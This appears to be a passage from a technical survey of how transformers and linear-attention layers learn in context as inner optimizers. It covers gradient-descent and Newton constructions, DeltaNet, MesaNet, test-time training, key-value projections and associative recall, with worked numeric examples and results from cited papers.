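Induction heads offer a rival explanation. They also start by joining neighbouring tokens, but then they retrieve stored content instead of fitting a model. With continuous observations, the head averages what followed earlier observations, weighted by their similarity to the current one:

ŝ_{t+1} = Σ_j w_j s_j,  with w_j proportional to exp(β s_{j−1}·s_t)

When β is large, the head in effect copies what followed the best match. Given the sequence 8, 4, 2, it takes a weighted average of 4 and 2, the numbers that followed 8 and 4, so its prediction cannot fall below 2. Regression fits the rule "halve the last number" and predicts 1.

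The two methods also behave differently as the number of dimensions grows. In a high-dimensional space, few earlier observations lie close to the current one, so retrieval has few useful matches. von Oswald and colleagues increased the dimension and lengthened the context in proportion. Retrieval became less accurate even with the best β for each dimension, while the error of regularized least squares hardly changed. Retrieval also needs a strongly nonlinear softmax, but the trained transformers' later layers became closer to linear as the dimension increased.

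Together these results make retrieval an unlikely explanation for the high-dimensional tasks. The evidence is weaker for low-dimensional tasks, where the linear replacements fitted less well. The results also do not carry over directly to language, because names and phrases can recur exactly, whereas random vectors do not. The systems in these experiments had continuous states and no hierarchical structure, and the researchers describe them as far from language.

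### When training leads to gradient descent

Training may not find suitable weights even when they exist. In *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) proved that training does find them for one linear attention layer under certain conditions. In their sequences, each token is a diagonal matrix times the one before, and the matrix changes the phase of each coordinate but not its size. The layer receives tokens that already contain the previous observation, and its weights start in the same diagonal pattern as the construction.

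The remaining condition is that, in the first token of each sequence, any product of coordinates in which some coordinate appears only once must average to zero, and a few higher moments must be finite. Independent coordinates with mean zero and finite moments, such as Gaussian ones, meet this condition. The condition keeps the off-diagonal weights at zero throughout training, and the layer then converges to performing one step of gradient descent starting from a zero matrix.

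A layer that takes that step may still predict badly. For Gaussian starting values with variance σ² and long training sequences, the learned step size settles at 1/(5σ²). In a long test sequence, a coordinate that starts at x would need a step size of 1/x². The layer's prediction is therefore the correct answer multiplied by about x²/(5σ²), which averages one fifth. As in the example with 8, 4, 2, one step size has to serve sequences of different scales. If the first token instead has a single nonzero coordinate, always c or −c, a step size of 1/c² works for every sequence and the layer predicts correctly.

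Zheng and colleagues proved that when every sequence starts with the same vector of ones, the layer does not learn plain gradient descent unless they block the updates to its off-diagonal weights. In simulations, the weights looked more like a step of preconditioned gradient descent. The data therefore help determine which algorithm the layer learns, even when the architecture and loss are the same.

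In *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?*, Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024) extended this kind of analysis to a linear attention layer that runs several times with the same weights. For Gaussian regression data with enough examples, the best such model takes several gradient steps with a preconditioner close to the inverse covariance of the training distribution. They also proved that training comes close to this solution when the input coordinates are independent and have equal variance. The learned preconditioner is the same for every prompt, whereas least squares computes a new inverse from each prompt.

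More recent proofs cover classification. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) analyses training on logistic regression, where the targets are classes, and shows that two key blocks of weights stay proportional to the identity matrix. In both the regression and classification proofs, this simple structure makes it possible to read the trained layer as an optimizer.

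### Other algorithms that fit the same behaviour

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed a different algorithm for multi-layer models in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*. They trained 12-layer softmax transformers on noiseless problems with 20-dimensional inputs and up to 40 examples, and obtained a prediction from every layer by retraining only the final readout. For each layer, they then looked for the number of steps of a known algorithm that gave the most similar errors.

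Their main candidate was the iterative Newton method. It approximates the inverse of the overlap matrix H through a series of matrices M, each computed from the last by

M ← 2M − M H M

For the sequence 8, 4, 2, H is 80. If M starts at 0.01, its relative error is 0.2. Newton's method squares the error at each step, reducing it to 0.04 and then 0.0016. The simple method from Proposition 2 multiplies the error by a constant 0.2 at each step, so it reaches 0.04 and then 0.008.

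Each middle layer of the transformer made about as much progress as three Newton iterations. To match this, gradient descent would have needed exponentially more steps with each layer. On badly conditioned data, where the inputs' variance was 100 times as large along some directions as along others, the transformer still matched 21 Newton iterations, but gradient descent took about 2,000 steps to converge. Plain gradient descent with one step per layer cannot explain these results.

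Fu and colleagues do not conclude that the network runs Newton's method in particular, because BFGS, another fast method, tracked its layers equally well. They also proved that a transformer with k + 8 layers can carry out k Newton iterations, but like the gradient construction, this shows only that suitable weights exist. The two camps overlap more than their names suggest. GD++ already goes beyond plain gradient descent by changing the data at each layer, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge a later finding that a variant of gradient descent can imitate Newton's method by implicitly approximating the inverse. Each layer's predictions can show how fast the error falls, but several algorithms reduce it at the same speed.

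The same study trained an LSTM, an older recurrent network with a fixed-size memory. Its errors were smaller on recent examples than on early ones, as in online gradient descent, which for this task is the delta rule. Fu and colleagues suggest that limited memory makes the LSTM tend towards this kind of learning, while a transformer can use attention to access every past example.

*In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) raises the same doubt about gradient descent in a much smaller model, using the problem of fitting a straight line through a few points. Gradient descent needs four steps to match an implementation of the exact formula. A construction from *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) takes only two steps, yet it requires a transformer slightly larger than the small model. The small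 model therefore seems too simple to run four steps, although a smaller construction could overturn this argument.

### The dispute over pretrained language models

The networks described so far were all trained on the same kind of problem that researchers then used to study them. Whether language models trained on ordinary text also learn in context by gradient descent is a separate question. The main debate about it took place in 2022 and 2023 and relied on models that are now old and small.

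Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, proposed that examples in a prompt act as implicit fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is further training of a model's weights on a particular task. They dropped the softmax and split the attention output into two parts:

output = (W_0 + Σ_i v_i k_i^T) q

W_0 comes from the question, and the sum comes from the examples. Because that sum has the form of a gradient update, Dai and colleagues called the values "meta-gradients". But the form alone does not show that the values encode errors on the task, which they do in Proposition 1.

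The experiments used two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, and six classification datasets. They compared putting up to 32 examples in the prompt with one pass of fine-tuning on the same examples, which changed only the key and value projections. Of the questions a model got right after fine-tuning but not before, it also got more than 85% right with examples in the prompt. The two procedures changed the attention outputs in somewhat similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.19 for the smaller model, compared with roughly zero for random changes. However, the procedures were far from interchangeable. On one sentiment dataset, the smaller model reached 92.7% accuracy with examples in the prompt and 73.9% after fine-tuning.

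*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with untrained models, which cannot learn in context. On most of the datasets, these scored at least as high as the trained model for similarity of attention outputs. Part of the original score came from rescaling the vectors before subtracting them, which can give two unrelated random changes a similarity of 0.25, more than the reported average. But by a corrected measure of changes in attention patterns, the trained model beat the untrained ones on three of five datasets, so some resemblance may remain.

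Deutch and colleagues also pointed out that a layer in a forward pass can use information only from the layers below it, whereas the gradient in ordinary fine-tuning also depends on the layers above. When they let each layer learn from its own early prediction, the average similarity of attention outputs rose from 0.10 to 0.17, which is still low. Their criticism applies to the idea that a prompt imitates fine-tuning of the whole model, but not to the synthetic results, because there the optimizer adjusts a small linear model inside the network's activations and its gradient does not pass through later layers.

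Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, compared in-context learning with gradient descent in LLaMA-7B. They fine-tuned either the whole model or a single layer's value matrix, which stood in for the hidden linear model. The ten most likely next words differed more between fine-tuning and prompting than between two prompts with the same examples in different orders. This is good evidence against the versions of gradient descent they tested, but they could not search every part of the network that might serve as the hidden model.

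Two of their other arguments are weaker. They observe that the order of examples affects prompting but not a gradient step on the whole batch. Yet a network that binds every pair of neighbouring tokens would also be sensitive to order, because the order determines the spurious pairs. They also calculate that the hand-built key and query matrices would be more than 99.99% zeros at LLaMA's size, whereas the real matrices have far fewer near-zero entries. But rotating the coordinates in which the construction stores inputs and targets would fill the matrices with nonzero entries without changing the algorithm.

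A newer line of work again describes prompting as a change of weights. *Learning without training* (2025) shows that context has the same effect on a transformer block as a change to the first weight matrix of its feed-forward network, the part that processes each position separately. Suppose attention passes the vector a to this matrix W without the context, and a + δ with it. Then

W(a + δ) = (W + (Wδ)a^T/‖a‖²) a

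The change to W is a single outer product, like a delta-rule write. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result to every token position and to more realistic blocks. The equation is exact for any W and δ, provided a is not zero. It therefore holds for an untrained network too, so it cannot show that training produced an optimizer.

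## Which parts are fixed and which are learned

Any inner optimizer, built-in or learned, has six parts: training pairs, a loss, a model class, a starting point, an update rule and a step size. The model class is the set of functions the optimizer can choose from, such as all linear maps. A layer's designers can write each part into the equations or let the layer learn it in training.

The table compares five designs from the earlier sections with end-to-end test-time training (TTT-E2E), which Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) introduced in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*. A TTT-E2E model keeps training some of its weights on the text it reads, using the ordinary next-token loss. The softmax column describes the optimizer that researchers found in small transformers trained on synthetic tasks. Other transformers may not contain one.

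| Part | Softmax transformer | Linear attention | DeltaNet | TTT-MLP | Mesa layer | TTT-E2E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | Learned | Learned | Learned | Learned | Learned | Fixed: the text so far and the next token |
| Loss | Learned | Fixed: negative dot product | Fixed: squared error | Fixed: squared error | Fixed: squared error over all pairs. Learned: regularizer and weight of each pair | Fixed: next-token error |
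| Model class | Learned | Fixed: linear map | Fixed: linear map | Fixed: two-layer network | Fixed: linear map | Fixed: feed-forward layers within the network |
| Starting point | Learned | Fixed: zero | Fixed: zero | Learned | None: the exact solution does not depend on one | Learned |
| Update rule | Learned | Fixed: one gradient step per token | Fixed: one gradient step per token | Fixed: gradient steps in batches of 16 tokens | Fixed: solve for the minimum | Fixed: one gradient step per 1,000 tokens or so |
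| Step size | Learned | Fixed: 1 | Learned | Learned | None | Fixed |

Some learned parts, such as starting points and the Mesa layer's regularizer, are constants once training ends, unlike keys, values and learned step sizes.

Even the model class can be learned. When von Oswald and colleagues trained softmax transformers on nonlinear sequences, the early feed-forward layers developed features resembling those that generated the data. Later layers could then fit a linear model to these features.

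Heads that run the same code can still have very different problems to solve. In trained MesaNets, von Oswald and colleagues measured the condition number of H_t + Λ, which is the ratio between the most and the least that this matrix stretches a vector. A high number means that the keys cover some directions much better than others, so the solver needs more steps. In almost every layer, the number grew as the text got longer in one or two heads and stayed fairly low in the rest.

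### Two descriptions of linear attention

Linear attention fits on both sides of the divide between built-in and learned optimizers. According to its equations, it takes steps on a dot-product loss over its own keys and values. After training on the synthetic sequences, the same layer takes a gradient step on the squared error of a model that predicts the next observation. Both descriptions are correct, and expanding the squared error shows why:

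½‖Sk − v‖² = −v^T S k + ½‖Sk‖² + ½‖v‖²

The first term on the right is the dot-product loss, and the last does not depend on S. The gradients of the two losses therefore differ only by S k k^T, the gradient of ½‖Sk‖². This is zero when S is zero, so both losses give the same first write, βv_1k_1^T. At the second token, their gradients differ by β(k_1·k_2)v_1k_2^T, which is zero only if the keys are orthogonal or the first write was zero.

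Suppose a layer repeatedly receives the value 2 under the key 1, with a step size of 0.5. Starting from 0, the state goes to 1, 2, 3 and so on with the dot-product loss, while with the squared error it goes to 1, 1.5 and 1.75, approaching 2. Over a whole sequence, linear attention therefore matches only one gradient step on the squared error, starting from zero and using all the pairs so far. A second step would require the errors left over from the first, which a single linear attention layer does not compute.

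The two descriptions also differ on the starting point. In the trained layer, each value is η(s_j − Φ_0 s_{j−1}), the scaled error of a starting predictor Φ_0. For the sequence 8, 4, 2 with Φ_0 = 0.4 and η = 1/80, the starting predictor's errors are 4 − 3.2 = 0.8 and 2 − 1.6 = 0.4, so the layer writes 0.01 under the key 8 and 0.005 under the key 4. Its final state is 0.01 × 8 + 0.005 × 4 = 0.1, and adding this to Φ_0 gives 0.5, the correct rule.

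The state in the equations went from 0 to 0.1, while the predictor in the regression went from 0.4 to 0.5. The other 0.4 comes from the network's trained weights, so an investigator who looked only at the state would find 0.1 and could not tell that the network's predictor was now "halve the last number".

Because training sets both η and Φ_0, von Oswald and colleagues compare the result to model-agnostic meta-learning. That method trains a starting point from which a model can learn a new task in a few gradient steps.

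### Training the starting point

TTT-E2E applies the same idea to language modelling. Let ℓ_t(W) be the error in predicting token t with weights W. An older approach, dynamic evaluation, trains a model in the ordinary way, by minimizing the average of ℓ_t(W_0), and then keeps updating the weights on the text the model reads. Its training doesn't account for those later updates. TTT-E2E instead minimizes the average of ℓ_t(W_{t−1}), the error after the updates made so far, so its training has to differentiate through those updates.

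The best starting points for these two objectives can be far apart. Suppose a model predicts wx, and half of its sequences contain the pair x = 1, y = 0 while the other half contain x = 2, y = 2. Without updates, the best compromise is w = 0.8. If the model instead takes one gradient step with η = 0.25 before being scored on the same pair, starting from 0.8 takes it to the correct w = 1 on the second kind of sequence but only to 0.6 on the first, where the correct value is 0. Starting from w = 0, which predicts much worse without updates, takes it to the correct value on both.

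Tandon and colleagues compared two sets of starting weights for a transformer without attention layers, which can use earlier tokens only by updating its weights on them. The updates barely improved its predictions when it started from ordinary weights. When the starting weights had been trained for these updates, it predicted almost as well as a transformer with full attention over 128 tokens.

The full model attends to about the most recent 8,000 tokens and stores older information by updating feed-forward layers in the last quarter of its blocks. Each of these blocks also has a second feed-forward layer that stays unchanged, to protect what the model learned in training. The attention layers stay unchanged too, because updating them made the outer loop unstable.

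TTT-E2E's inner loss uses no learned keys or values, which makes it a hard case for the idea that they account for the gains from test-time training. In a comparison of 760-million-parameter models, a version that learned to map keys to values had a next-token loss of 2.819. Replacing that objective with next-token prediction lowered the loss to 2.806. This gain of 0.013 is larger than the 0.008 that the key-value version gained over a model with no test-time training. At least in this setting, a fixed objective did better than one whose inputs and targets were learned.

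TTT-E2E still has learned representations that act as keys and values, although no projection matrix produces them for that purpose. For any weight matrix that receives an input a, the gradient is δa^T, where δ is the error signal at the matrix's output. Each gradient step therefore stores error signals under input vectors. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact to describe ordinary training as a memory that maps inputs to their errors. In TTT-E2E, the input vectors act as keys and depend on the trained layers below, while the error signals act as values and depend on the trained layers above.

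Knowing the loss is also not enough to predict which details the model will keep. With 3 billion parameters and 128,000 tokens of context, TTT-E2E predicted text better than full attention. But it found a pass key hidden in a text of that length 6% of the time, while full attention found it 99% of the time. Attention to recent tokens alone reached 7%, so the updates apparently did not help with this task.

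A learned starting point matters less in some other designs. When Sun and colleagues added one to the version of their layer that is equivalent to linear attention, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose slightly from 15.23 to 15.27. They kept it because later changes to the layer did not train stably without it.

### Algorithms that span several layers

A stack of layers can learn which algorithm to run even when each layer's optimizer is fixed. Leaving out the regularizer, the earlier construction for deep linear transformers improves a guess h by the rule h ← h + α(s_t − Hh), with H = Σ s_{j−1}s_{j−1}^T. A linear attention layer can compute the term −αHh if its key is s_{j−1}, its value is −αs_{j−1} and its query is h. Under its built-in loss, this layer learns to map each observation to a shrunken, negated copy of itself. This task has no apparent use except to supply one term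 in the update of h.

For the sequence 8, 4, 2 with α = 0.01, each layer's state is −0.01 × (64 + 16) = −0.8, and each layer changes h to h + 0.02 − 0.8h. Over many layers, h approaches 0.025. A final layer multiplies h by 4×8 + 2×4 = 40 to get 1, the least-squares prediction. Together, the layers solve a regression problem that does not appear in any single layer's built-in loss.

Trained networks appear to learn something similar to this construction. A six-layer linear attention network came close to the error of a single Mesa layer, and its error almost exactly matched that of six steps of the construction. These experiments used linear attention, so they don't show whether stacks of DeltaNet layers learn comparable algorithms.

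Layers can also cooperate through a shared memory. In *Universal Test-Time Training*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) let all layers read and write one pool of small networks, so an early layer can read what a deep layer wrote while processing the previous stretch of text. At 124 million parameters, their model scored 15.5% on RULER, a test of retrieval from long texts. A version that gave each layer its own share of the same total memory scored 2.6 points lower. Performance also fell when Cai and colleagues blocked a trained model's layers from reading one another's writes. Describing each layer's inner loss separately would miss this exchange.

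### What counts as a mesa-optimizer

Researchers disagree about how many of the six parts must be learned for a network to count as containing a mesa-optimizer. Von Oswald and colleagues reserve the term for optimizers that arise through training, which includes trained linear attention but not DeltaNet. The distinction is small, because both layers have a built-in update and learned keys and values. But linear attention performs regression on the squared error only if training finds suitable weights, while DeltaNet's equations contain the squared error from the start.

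In *MesaNet*, von Oswald and colleagues relate their layer to mesa-optimization because training discovers the layer's objectives, "though not the optimizers themselves". Strictly speaking, training discovers only part of each objective, because the designers chose the squared error.

The Mesa layer's mix of built-in and learned parts matters for the safety concern behind the term "mesa-optimizer", which is about objectives that programmers did not specify. The layer's objective is partly unspecified even though its optimizer is built in, so an unspecified objective does not require a learned optimizer. The objective is also very narrow, since it only concerns fitting values to keys within one sequence. Reserving "mesa-optimizer" for learned optimizers is clearer, because otherwise a Mesa layer with random weights would count as one.

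*Nested Learning*, by Behrouz and colleagues, treats a model and its training procedure as a set of optimization problems. It sorts them into levels by how often each component changes, instead of dividing the components into fixed and learned. Linear attention has two levels, the outer loop and the inner loop. Gradient descent with momentum also has two. Momentum keeps a running sum of past gradients, and for a linear layer each gradient is an outer product of an error and an input, so the sum builds up in the same way as linear attention's state.

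In Behrouz and colleagues' framework, any system with several levels learns in context, and pre-training is a form of in-context learning whose context is the whole training set. The classification depends only on the architecture and the training method, so it is the same before and after training and cannot detect an algorithm that training has spread across several layers. Behrouz and colleagues also propose a model that learns its own update algorithm, which would move the update rule from the fixed parts to the learned ones.

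### Testing a label that fits every layer

Describing an additive layer as an optimizer is uninformative, because every additive update is a gradient step on some loss. Suppose a layer adds a matrix U_t to its state, where U_t depends on the token but not on the state. The loss −Σ_{ij} U_ij S_ij has the gradient −U_t, so adding U_t is a gradient descent step on that loss even if U_t consists of random numbers. The description can be informative when the update depends on the state, because some of these updates, such as Gated DeltaNet-2's, are generally not the gradient of any loss.

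The label is also broad enough to cover softmax attention. Suppose we want a single vector c that summarizes the stored values for a query q, with a larger weight s_i on pairs whose keys k_i are close to q. Minimizing Σ s_i‖v_i − c‖² gives the weighted average c = Σ s_i v_i / Σ s_i. *Test-time regression* uses the weights s_i = exp(−‖k_i − q‖²/(2√d)). When keys and queries have length one, ‖k_i − q‖² equals 2 − 2k_i·q, so the weights are proportional to exp(k_i·q/√d) and c is the output of softmax attention. Every softmax layer with such keys and queries therefore solves a separate regression problem exactly for each query, without gradient steps. *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* (2026) applies a different label just as broadly, by rewriting even multi-layer nonlinear inner loops as a form of linear attention.

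Still, stating the loss, the model class and the update rule leads to testable predictions. *Test-time regression* predicts that linear attention will do badly when the entries of the keys are correlated, because it ignores the matrix H that records these correlations. The paper tests this by running several layers without trained weights on a sequence of 256 keys with correlated entries. Each value was the next key, scaled to length one, and the process that generated the keys changed after the first quarter of the sequence.

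Linear attention made the largest errors. Least squares with equal weight on every pair could not adapt to the change because it kept fitting the old data too. Softmax attention adapted quickly. A new variant that fits a local linear function instead of a constant did even better, but it requires too much computation for long sequences. This ranking follows from which pairs each method weights and whether it corrects for correlated keys.

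The same paper's explanation of query-key normalization is less convincing. Engineers scale keys and queries to a standard length because this stabilizes the training of large transformers, and the derivation above needs the same scaling. But the practice came before the explanation. Sun and colleagues also derive softmax attention from the same kind of weighted average without scaling, by allowing similarity measures that are not based on distance.

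Treating a layer as an optimizer has also helped researchers design better layers. Starting from a layer equivalent to linear attention, Sun and colleagues lowered perplexity from 15.27 to 14.05 by adding normalization and a skip connection to the inner model. Taking gradients in batches of 16 tokens instead of 2,048 lowered it to 12.35. Both changes altered fixed parts of the layer, so the choice of optimizer affects how well a model predicts.

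In the experiment with correlated keys, however, the researchers chose the keys and values themselves. A trained network might instead produce orthogonal keys, which would remove linear attention's disadvantage. Predicting which layer will do better therefore requires knowing what keys the network has learned to produce.

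## Keys, values and queries decide what the layer learns

Learned projections determine which pairs of vectors a layer's state has to fit, and the update rule determines how the state fits them. Sun and colleagues consider the choice of pairs arguably the most important part of a test-time-training layer, because it determines which features of a text the state learns.

The projections come from modifying a simpler task, in which the state learns to restore a token's vector x_t from a corrupted copy. One way to corrupt x_t is to map it to fewer dimensions with a learned projection, W_K x_t. Some of the information in x_t may not be worth remembering, so a second learned projection, W_V x_t, replaces x_t as the target. The state f now takes inputs with fewer entries than x_t, so reading from it requires a third projection, W_Q x_t. This third projection also lets the layer look up something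 other than what it has just written.

With the same delta rule, each choice of the three matrices defines a different reconstruction task. Suppose x_t describes an animal and its colour in separate entries. If W_K selects the animal and W_V selects the colour, the state learns the colour of each animal. If W_K selects the colour and W_V selects the animal, the state learns which animal has each colour. If both select the animal, it learns to copy the animal.

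The choice between these tasks has to be made in the outer loop, because minimizing the inner loss would favor a task with nothing to learn. If W_V is zero and the state starts at zero, the inner loss is zero at every token and the state stays at zero.

Designers can still influence the task in less visible ways. *Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers* (Hu, 2026) describes how the released code for TTT-Linear and TTT-MLP trains the state on the target v_t − k_t. This matches the prediction x + LN(Wx) given earlier, where the key supplies part of the answer and the state has to learn only the difference. Layer normalization also fixes the spread of the state's prediction, up to a trained gain and offset, so the inner loop can change the prediction's pattern but not its overall size.

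### A recall task

In the sequence "A 1 B 2 A ?", each letter comes before its number, and the right continuation is 1. Researchers use longer versions of this task, called associative recall, to test sequence models. The letters are cues and the numbers are responses. Suppose that the tokens' vectors have length one and are at right angles to one another, and that the projections leave them unchanged. The layer then makes these writes:

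| Token | Key and value from the same token | Key from the previous token, value from the current one |
|---|---|---|
| A | A → A | none |
| 1 | 1 → 1 | A → 1 |
| B | B → B | 1 → B |
| 2 | 2 → 2 | B → 2 |
| A | A → A | 2 → A |
| Read with the query A | A | 1 |

A different W_K or W_V would not help the layer in the middle column. The pairings change between sequences, so no fixed matrix can turn A into 1, and the vector for A contains no information about the token after it. A better optimizer would not help either, because even exact least squares would only learn "A → A" more accurately.

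The layer in the right-hand column answers correctly, but it also stores pairs that the task never uses, such as 1 → B. Such a pair can be useful in ordinary text, where B may well follow 1 again. It does no harm here because the keys for 1 and A are at right angles.

When keys overlap, a write at one key also changes what the layer reads at the other. *Memory by Design* (2026) defines the "confusion" between two keys as the change a write causes at the other key divided by the change at its own. For linear attention and the delta rule, this ratio is |k·k′|/‖k‖², where k is the key of the write and k′ is the other key. The delta rule often makes smaller writes than linear attention, but the same fraction of each write reaches the other key. Suppose the keys for A and 1 have a dot product of 0.3, and the step size is 1. Before the write 1 → B, reading the state at the key for 1 returns 0.3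 times the vector for 1. The layer therefore writes B minus this amount. 30% of that correction also reaches the read at A, which becomes 0.91 times 1 plus 0.3 times B. The right answer, 1, still has the largest weight, but a long text contains many such overlaps, and their effects can add up.

*Test-time regression* tests this construction with a single trained layer, 64-dimensional keys and no feed-forward network. With 64 cue-response pairs, linear attention solved the task at every sequence length, so length itself was not the obstacle. With 128 pairs, a least-squares layer solved the task perfectly but linear attention did not. The paper's explanation is that 128 keys cannot all be at right angles in 64 dimensions. But the responses also serve as keys in the unused pairs, so even with 64 pairs there were more keys than dimensions. Right angles are therefore sufficient for linear attention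 to solve the task, but not necessary if the spill-over is too weak to change the answer.

### Where the shift comes from

Most recurrent language models combine neighbouring tokens with a short convolution. It is applied after the projection and replaces each entry of a key with a weighted sum of that entry over the last few tokens, usually four including the current one. Values and queries have their own convolutions. Weights of 0 on the current token and 1 on the previous one would give the keys in the right-hand column of the table. According to *Test-time regression*, removing these convolutions from purely recurrent models makes them much worse. Models with softmax attention can do without them because an early attention layer can learn to copy the previous token, as the first layer did in the synthetic experiments on next-token prediction.

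In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) located this step in small models trained on recall with 32 pairs. They corrupted the relevant cue in the prompt, which stopped the model from answering correctly. They then restored the original internal vector at a single position, between the first and second layers, and checked whether the model recovered the correct answer.

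In softmax transformers, restoring the vector at the response's position brought the answer back completely. That vector already contained information about the response's cue, as in an induction head. In DeltaNet, restoring the vector at the response's position had no effect, but restoring the one at the final query brought the answer back. The largest DeltaNet model gave the right answer a probability of 84.8% on intact prompts, 1.3% after the corruption and 84.7% after this restoration. Its first layer had therefore bound the pair, stored it and retrieved the response.

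Mamba, an earlier relative of Mamba-2, also retrieved the response with one layer in all but one of the model sizes tested. It failed to learn the task when its convolution covered only the current token, but succeeded with a width of two tokens. Arora and colleagues intervened inside the layer and confirmed that the convolution moves information about the cue to later positions. Hyena also has a convolution but performed poorly, so a convolution alone is not sufficient.

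Mamba learned a second task even without its convolutions. In this task, built from a small grammar, a cue and its response need not be neighbours, and Mamba used one layer to bind the tokens and another to retrieve the response. Where a network binds its pairs therefore depends on the architecture and the task, so investigators have to locate it by experiment.

### Replacing the convolution with local attention

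A short convolution weights tokens by their distance alone. Song and Chen (2026), in *One Token, Many Lessons*, illustrate this limitation with "Yesterday Alice thanked Bob" and "Alice warmly thanked Bob". Alice is two positions before Bob in the first sentence and three in the second, so a fixed set of weights cannot always pick out the person who did the thanking. Song and Chen replaced the convolutions with attention over the same four tokens, so that the weights also depend on the tokens' content, and kept the update rules the same.

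They trained one model of each design, each with about 340 million parameters, on 15 billion tokens of text. With Kimi Delta Attention, local attention lowered perplexity from 11.12 to 10.92 and raised average accuracy on 14 retrieval tests from 38.8% to 43.6%. With Gated DeltaNet-2, it lowered perplexity from 11.62 to 11.47 and raised accuracy from 35.0% to 40.3%. In both cases the optimizer stayed the same, and the gains came from changing the keys, values and queries it received. A convolution whose weights depended on the current token lowered the perplexity of Gated DeltaNet-2 by almost as much as local attention did, but retrieval accuracy fell to 32.9%, so making the weights depend on content is not enough on its own to improve retrieval.

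The learned weights are less tidy than in the recall example. In the Kimi Delta Attention model, the largest weight was on the current token in 94% of cases for queries, 62% for keys and 61% for values. It was on the previous token in 32% of cases for keys and 35% for values.

If every key and value were an equal blend of the current and previous tokens, linear attention could not solve the recall task. After "A 1 B 2 A", the query A would return 1 and 2 in equal amounts, because 1 followed the first A and 2 preceded the second. To record the order, a head has to weight the tokens differently in its keys than in its values. The published figures are averages over all heads and layers, so individual heads may do this even though the averages for keys and values are similar.

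Local attention also made successive key-value pairs more similar. Song and Chen measured the distance between neighbouring pairs on a scale where identical vectors score 0 and vectors of equal length at right angles score about 1.41. In the last layer of the Kimi Delta Attention model, the distance fell from 1.24 to 0.69. When the delta rule receives nearly the same pair several times in a row, its writes resemble several gradient steps on one example. The code specifies one step per token, but the number of steps the layer effectively takes on a pair depends partly on the keys and values.

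To test whether this repetition strengthens a memory, Song and Chen removed a token's contribution to the keys and values of the next three positions. In the ninth of 18 layers, the next write reduced the state's error on the token's own pair in 65.6% of cases before the removal and 37.8% after it.

The overall benefit was small, however. Even with the contributions in place, the error on the original pair grew by an average of 0.235 times the size of its value over the three positions, and removing them added only 0.021. In a separate test on retrieval prompts, making the same change in that layer alone had no clear effect on the model's answer.

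Similar pairs also don't guarantee this benefit. In Gated DeltaNet-2, local attention made neighbouring pairs more alike, but the next write then reduced the earlier error less often in the middle and last layers. The model's separate erase and write gates can change the direction of a correction even when the keys and values barely change.

### Easy and hard problems in the same model

Overlapping keys could help explain why the condition number kept growing in one or two heads per layer of the trained MesaNets. For two keys of length one, the condition number of H is 1 when they are at right angles, 4 when their dot product is 0.6, and 199 when it is 0.99. To tell such similar keys apart, the solver has to magnify the small difference between them.

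But the projections may not account for the whole difference between heads. Suppose every key has length one and points in the same direction, and the regularizer is 0.1. Without forgetting, H reaches 1,000 in that direction after 1,000 tokens, while an unused direction has only the regularizer. The condition number is then 1,000.1/0.1, or about 10,000. With the same keys and a forget gate of 0.9, the sum levels off at 10 and the condition number never exceeds 101. Von Oswald and colleagues observed that the heads needing more solver steps often have forget gates close to 1 regardless of the input. Some heads may therefore have hard problems because they keep old keys rather than because their keys are unusually alike.

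The hard heads matter for prediction. Giving every head fewer solver steps increased the model's errors most for tokens late in the text, where these heads have the hardest problems. Letting each head stop at a looser tolerance increased the errors evenly across the text.

### What a key's coordinates mean

An investigator might hope to interpret a key entry by entry, for example by finding an entry that is large for names. In DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet, the write and the read give no special role to any single entry. Nazari and Rusch (2026), in *On State Reduction in Linear Attention*, prove that applying the same rotation T to all of a head's keys and queries leaves every output unchanged. If the rotated layer starts a DeltaNet write with the state S_{t-1}T^T, the write gives

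S_{t-1}T^T(I − β_t T k_t k_t^T T^T) + β_t v_t k_t^T T^T = S_t T^T

because T^T T is the identity. Reading this state with the rotated query T q_t returns S_t T^T T q_t = S_t q_t, the same output as before.

In the two-pair example from earlier, the delta rule ended with the state (0.64, −0.48), which returned 0.64 for the key (1, 0) and 0 for (0.6, 0.8). A quarter turn changes the keys to (0, 1) and (−0.8, 0.6) and the state to (0.48, 0.64). Every entry changes, but the reads are still 0.64 and 0.

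A rotation preserves dot products, which determine what the layer computes. The dot product of two keys gives the spill-over between them, and the dot product of a key and a query determines how strongly the query retrieves what the layer wrote under that key. So a dot product of 0.1 between the keys for mango and cherry describes the computation, while whether entry 17 is large for mango depends on the choice of coordinates.

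In linear attention, any invertible matrix can transform the keys without changing any output, as long as the queries undergo the matching inverse transformation. This can change the dot products between keys. The delta rule allows less freedom because it also uses each key to read the state before the write, so these dot products have to stay the same.

Some newer layers do not have this symmetry. In Kimi Delta Attention, for example, a rotation would mix key entries that have different forget gates. An individual entry in such a layer can have its own meaning, because its forget gate determines how long the layer keeps what it stores there.

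Even in DeltaNet, the symmetry applies to the finished keys and queries, but usually not to the weight matrices that produce them. If keys and queries were simply W_K x_t and W_Q x_t, replacing W_K and W_Q with T W_K and T W_Q would give an equivalent model. But the projection is usually followed by a convolution with separate weights for each entry, and often then by a nonlinear function.

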